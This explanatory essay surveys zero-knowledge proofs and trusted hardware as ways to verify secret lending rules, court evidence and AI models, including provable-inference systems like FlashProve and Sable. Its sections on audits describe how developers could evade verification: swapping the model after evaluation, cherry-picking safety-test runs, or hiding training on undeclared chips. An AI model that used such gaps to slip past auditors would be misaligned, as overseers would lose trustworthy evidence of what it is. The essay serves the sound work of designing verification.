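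*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) compares a cryptographic commitment to a locked box that the recipient holds while the committer keeps the key. Until the box is opened, the recipient can't tell whether it contains a fair rule, an unfair one or a blank page.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof establishes something about the contents while the box stays locked. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and Goldwasser is one of Bamberger's co-authors. Such a proof must have three properties:

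- Completeness: if the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, the checker accepts it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the checker almost certainly rejects it, even if the prover cheats.
- Zero knowledge: the checker learns only that the claim is true, even if the checker cheats.

Bamberger and colleagues adapt a story by Ron Aharoni to show how someone can prove he knows something without revealing it. A man boasts that he can tell at a glance how many needles are on a pine tree. His friend, a mathematician, secretly pulls off a handful, and he looks at the tree again and tells her how many she took. If she takes between 1 and 100 needles each time and he is only guessing, he has a one in 100 chance of being right once and a one in a million chance of being right three times in a row. She never learns how many needles are on the tree, only how many she took, which she could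 have counted herself.

A method from 1986 does the same for claims about digital files. It translates a claim into a network of points joined by lines. The prover can colour the points with three colours, with no line joining two points of the same colour, only if the claim is true. The prover puts the colour of each point in a separate commitment. The checker chooses a line, the prover opens the commitments for the points at its two ends, and the checker confirms that the colours differ. They repeat this many times, and the prover swaps the colours at random before each round so that the checker cannot work out the whole colouring.

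If the claim is false, at least one line joins two points of the same colour. In a network of 100 lines, a cheat therefore has at most a 99 per cent chance of passing each round. The chance of passing all of 2,000 rounds is at most about one in 500 million.

Real claims would need enormous networks, so modern systems use more efficient methods. They also need no back-and-forth between prover and checker. The prover runs its earlier messages through a hash function to generate the checker's random choices, which stops it from picking convenient ones. It can then publish a single file that anyone can check.

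### How an applicant would check her refusal

The lender could use the two techniques together as follows:

1. In January, it publishes c and lodges a copy with the banking regulator.
2. In March, the woman applies. She and the lender each keep a copy of her application, x, which lists her income, postcode and so on.
3. The lender applies its rule and refuses her.
4. It sends her a proof that there are some m and r for which H(m, r) = c, and that the rule m applied to x gives "refuse".
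5. She runs a public checking program on c, x, the decision and the proof.

If the program accepts the proof, she knows that the lender's January rule refuses an applicant with her details, so the refusal didn't come from a loan officer overriding the rule. She should compare c with the regulator's copy, because the lender could otherwise give each applicant a different c. She still doesn't know the threshold or what counted against her.

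Applicants can learn something about the rule by comparing results. If an applicant is refused a loan and her cousin across town gets one with the same income and credit history, the two can work out that the postcode matters. The lender could hide this from readers of its published totals by adding noise, as in differential privacy, but it can't add noise to individual decisions because each applicant needs her actual one.

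The lender could also prove facts about the rule itself, such as that swapping eastern postcodes for western ones would not have changed any of last year's 1,000 decisions. This would deal with the selective explanations that worried Busuioc and colleagues, in which a lender mentions the woman's income but not her postcode. But the lender must have committed to all 1,000 applications, including any it would rather leave out.

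### Proving which model wrote a reply

Lending rules are small, but a large language model does billions of calculations for each token, and until recently proving them was impractically slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described the best zero-knowledge methods as "thousands of times slower" than running the model. It was referring to zkLLM, a 2024 system that handled models of up to 13 billion parameters.

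Anthropic's researchers and academic collaborators released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently cannot tell whether a reply came from the model they asked for. A routing service may have substituted a cheaper one, or an attacker may have tampered with the text. With FlashProve, the provider commits to a model's weights and later proves that the committed model produced a given reply. ("Inference" means running a trained model to get answers.)

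The researchers tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the system then proves 24 requests at a time in a little under four minutes, or about nine seconds of graphics processor time per request.

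Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a competing system published the same month:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time on one graphics processor | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 3.7 minutes | One request of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
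| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check it on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The cost ratios are not directly comparable because FlashProve's baseline is vLLM, a widely used program for running models, while Solberg's is Sable's own engine. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is cheap for checking a disputed medical answer but expensive if every message in a chat needs a proof.

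Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve is more relevant to a developer with trade secrets, but according to Solberg it checks only one token by default, the model's most likely continuation of the text so far. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and FlashProve does not check those choices. If a provider cuts a reply short to save money, the proof still passes. Solberg has an interest in pointing out a rival's limits, but also credits FlashProve with hiding the weights and producing smaller proofs.

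Neither system proves the exact calculation that providers run today. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, so the result can vary slightly with the order of the additions. That variation can change a word, which can then change everything after it. A proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. The most likely next token in FlashProve's version differs from the original's at 7 to 9 per cent of positions in two sets of test texts, and in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B it differs at about 14 per cent. The replacement may still be nearly as capable as the original. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. But a provider that wants to prove what users received has to give them the replacement.

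*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's project, tries to prove replies from models as providers already run them, including their random choices. It took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and it has not finished its argument that the proof reveals nothing. The company Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of 12 August, the company had published nothing that would let anyone repeat the test.

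FlashProve would help the outside reviewers whose work depends on seeing a developer's real model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting about verification, notes that an auditor could use such proofs to check whether the running model is the one evaluators tested. At present, a developer could show METR one version and release another. If METR recorded the commitment of the model it tested, users could compare it with the proofs they received. This is still hypothetical. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve. Also, 1,024 tokens is only a page or two of text.

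### Proofs about training

A proof of inference starts from finished weights, so it does not show how the developer made them. To show this, the developer would have to commit to its training data and prove that training on that data produced the committed weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system for zero-knowledge proofs of language model training.

The cost of a proof matters more for training than for inference. A fiftyfold overhead adds a few cents to a reply, but it would turn a $100 million training run into a $5 billion one. A developer might accept that overhead for a brief round of fine-tuning on sensitive data, but is unlikely to accept it for training a whole frontier model.

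If training proofs became practical, they could help the illustrator who wants to know whether a developer used her drawings. Bamberger and colleagues mention that efficient proofs already exist for whether an item is in a list. A developer that had committed to its dataset could therefore prove that her file was absent, and she would not have to trust its denial. She would also need the training proof, because the developer could otherwise commit to a dataset without her file and train on another. The proof would cover only her exact file unless someone had first written a precise test for cropped and resized copies.

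Governments may want to know whether a developer is training models at all, perhaps to enforce an agreement to pause. Proofs of inference could show that the developer's chips were only answering users' questions, but Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, points out that this also requires a way to account for undeclared computation. A developer with 10,000 chips could prove everything that 8,000 of them did and train a new model on the other 2,000. Lui considers it even harder to check training directly, though doing so would allow some training to continue.

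### Running a test on sealed hardware

A cheaper approach is to trust a chip. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner cannot normally read. An auditor could use one to test a secret model:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the result.
2. The developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in her encrypted questions. Only the protected area can decrypt them.
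3. The chip runs the program, then signs the result together with hashes of the program and the model, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

In the earlier example of the ten test networks, the auditor would learn, without holding the weights, that the model broke into seven. The developer would not see her tests, so it could not train the next model to pass them. The chip does not have to construct a mathematical proof, so the audit need not take much longer than an ordinary test.

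Both sides must trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip well and kept its signing keys safe. According to noze, this kind of hardware attestation is available now, but only within the limits the vendor declares, which for Nvidia's H100 chip exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This exception matters in an audit because the developer often owns the machine and has the strongest motive to tamper with it. The auditor could insist on a machine in a building the developer does not control, but the developer would then worry about the security of its weights. Solberg notes that a cryptographic proof avoids this problem because it relies only on cryptographic assumptions, and anyone can check it later.

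An auditor who already has the weights can use a simpler method. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes how to take a compact fingerprint of the numbers a model computes while it writes. The auditor repeats the computation and compares the fingerprints to see whether the provider altered the model. A regulator with confidential access to the weights could do this, but the public could not.

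### Secrets in legal disputes

Bamberger and colleagues address a problem wider than AI. They use the term "verification dilemma" for cases in which someone can prove a fact only by revealing far more than that fact. A driver who shows a police officer her licence, for example, also reveals her date of birth. With a zero-knowledge proof, she could prove that the licence was valid without revealing anything else.

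The investment firm GHP told TargetSmart, a data company that works for Democratic campaigns, that it was interested in a deal and asked for confidential information. TargetSmart thought the requests went further than a valuation required, but handed over code, client details and contracts under a nondisclosure agreement. In a 2018 lawsuit, TargetSmart alleged that GHP represented its chief competitor and had leaked the material to that company. The agreement let TargetSmart sue but could not undo a leak.

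TargetSmart could instead have proved a few specific facts, such as its profit margin. That would have protected it well against an investor with a list of precise questions. But genuine buyers usually read a company's contracts partly to find problems they hadn't thought to ask about.

The US Federal Reserve keeps details of its annual stress tests secret so that banks cannot arrange their books to pass. Banks complain that their own calculations come out differently. The Federal Reserve could prove that it applied the same test to every bank, which would address suspicions of favouritism. But a government report also criticised the secrecy for making it harder for banks to comply. The proof would not make compliance easier, because a bank that failed would still not know what to change.

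When a company sues a rival for stealing its secret formula, each side holds half of the evidence and neither wants to show its formula to the other. Bamberger and colleagues suggest secure multiparty computation, a set of techniques that let several parties calculate a joint result without revealing what each contributed. The court would supply a test of similarity, the two companies would enter their formulas, and the court would learn only whether they were "close enough". The court would need to define "close enough" as a computer program before the test ran, although lawyers would normally argue about that definition at trial. It would also need some assurance that both companies had entered their real formulas.

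In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022) built a working prototype for criminal cases in which police want to keep their investigative software secret and the defendant has a right to challenge it. The police could prove claims about the software without showing it to the defence. This is much better than what Eric Loomis got in Wisconsin, where the court never examined COMPAS, but less than what Corey Pickett got in New Jersey. Pickett's experts could read the DNA program's source code and look for mistakes that nobody had suspected, whereas a proof covers only the claims someone has thought to test. Courts could reasonably accept proofs when the alternative is no access, but they should be wary of using them to replace inspection that a defendant would otherwise get.

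### What a valid proof leaves open

In 2013 a government report criticised the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, for choosing which applicants for tax-exempt status to review more closely by looking for words such as "tea party" in their names. Conservative groups appeared to receive more scrutiny than progressive ones. Bamberger and colleagues use the case to show why the public might want to check a secret audit rule. But the IRS could have proved that it applied this rule identically to every group. Only a proof about the right property, such as equal treatment of groups that differed only in name, would have exposed the problem, and somebody would have had to suspect the problem to ask for that proof.

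As with the secret tax-audit rule, a proof of compliance would not make a rule just. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to hold government agencies to secret rules, such as rules on when they may read encrypted data. The public could then know that an agency had obeyed its rule, but not whether the rule let agents read journalists' messages.

A proof also doesn't catch mistakes in the inputs. If the lender recorded the woman's income as 23,000 when it was 32,000, she would notice because she has a copy of x. She might not notice an error in a repayment history that the lender bought from a credit agency. The lender could require the agency to sign its records digitally and include the signature in the proof, but the signature would show only who supplied the records.

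Safety tests raise a similar problem. Suppose the company with the ten test networks commits to its model and proves that the model broke into only four of them. The proof would rule out a false score and a swapped model. But the company could have run the test twenty times with different instructions and published the lowest score, or withheld tools that attackers would use. An auditor can prevent some of this by fixing the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts in advance. To do that, she has to know what a serious attempt looks like, which requires expertise that cryptography can't provide.

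Someone must also check that the mathematical statement means what people think it means. FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify its protocol. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve comes with no promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and that someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out. The prover is not formally verified. A bug in it should not make the checking program accept a false claim if that program is sound, but the bug could leak the weights that the proof was supposed to hide.

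If the woman's checking program rejects the lender's proof, she gets an error message, which could mean fraud, a software bug or a damaged file. She would need a regulator or a court to order the lender to open its commitment, and a law that sets what the lender owes her if it can't. The lender might also stop sending proofs, just as many New York employers published no bias audits. A law could at least make a missing proof a violation in itself. Officials could then establish the violation without understanding the cryptography, as easily as the AI Office can establish that a training-data summary is missing.
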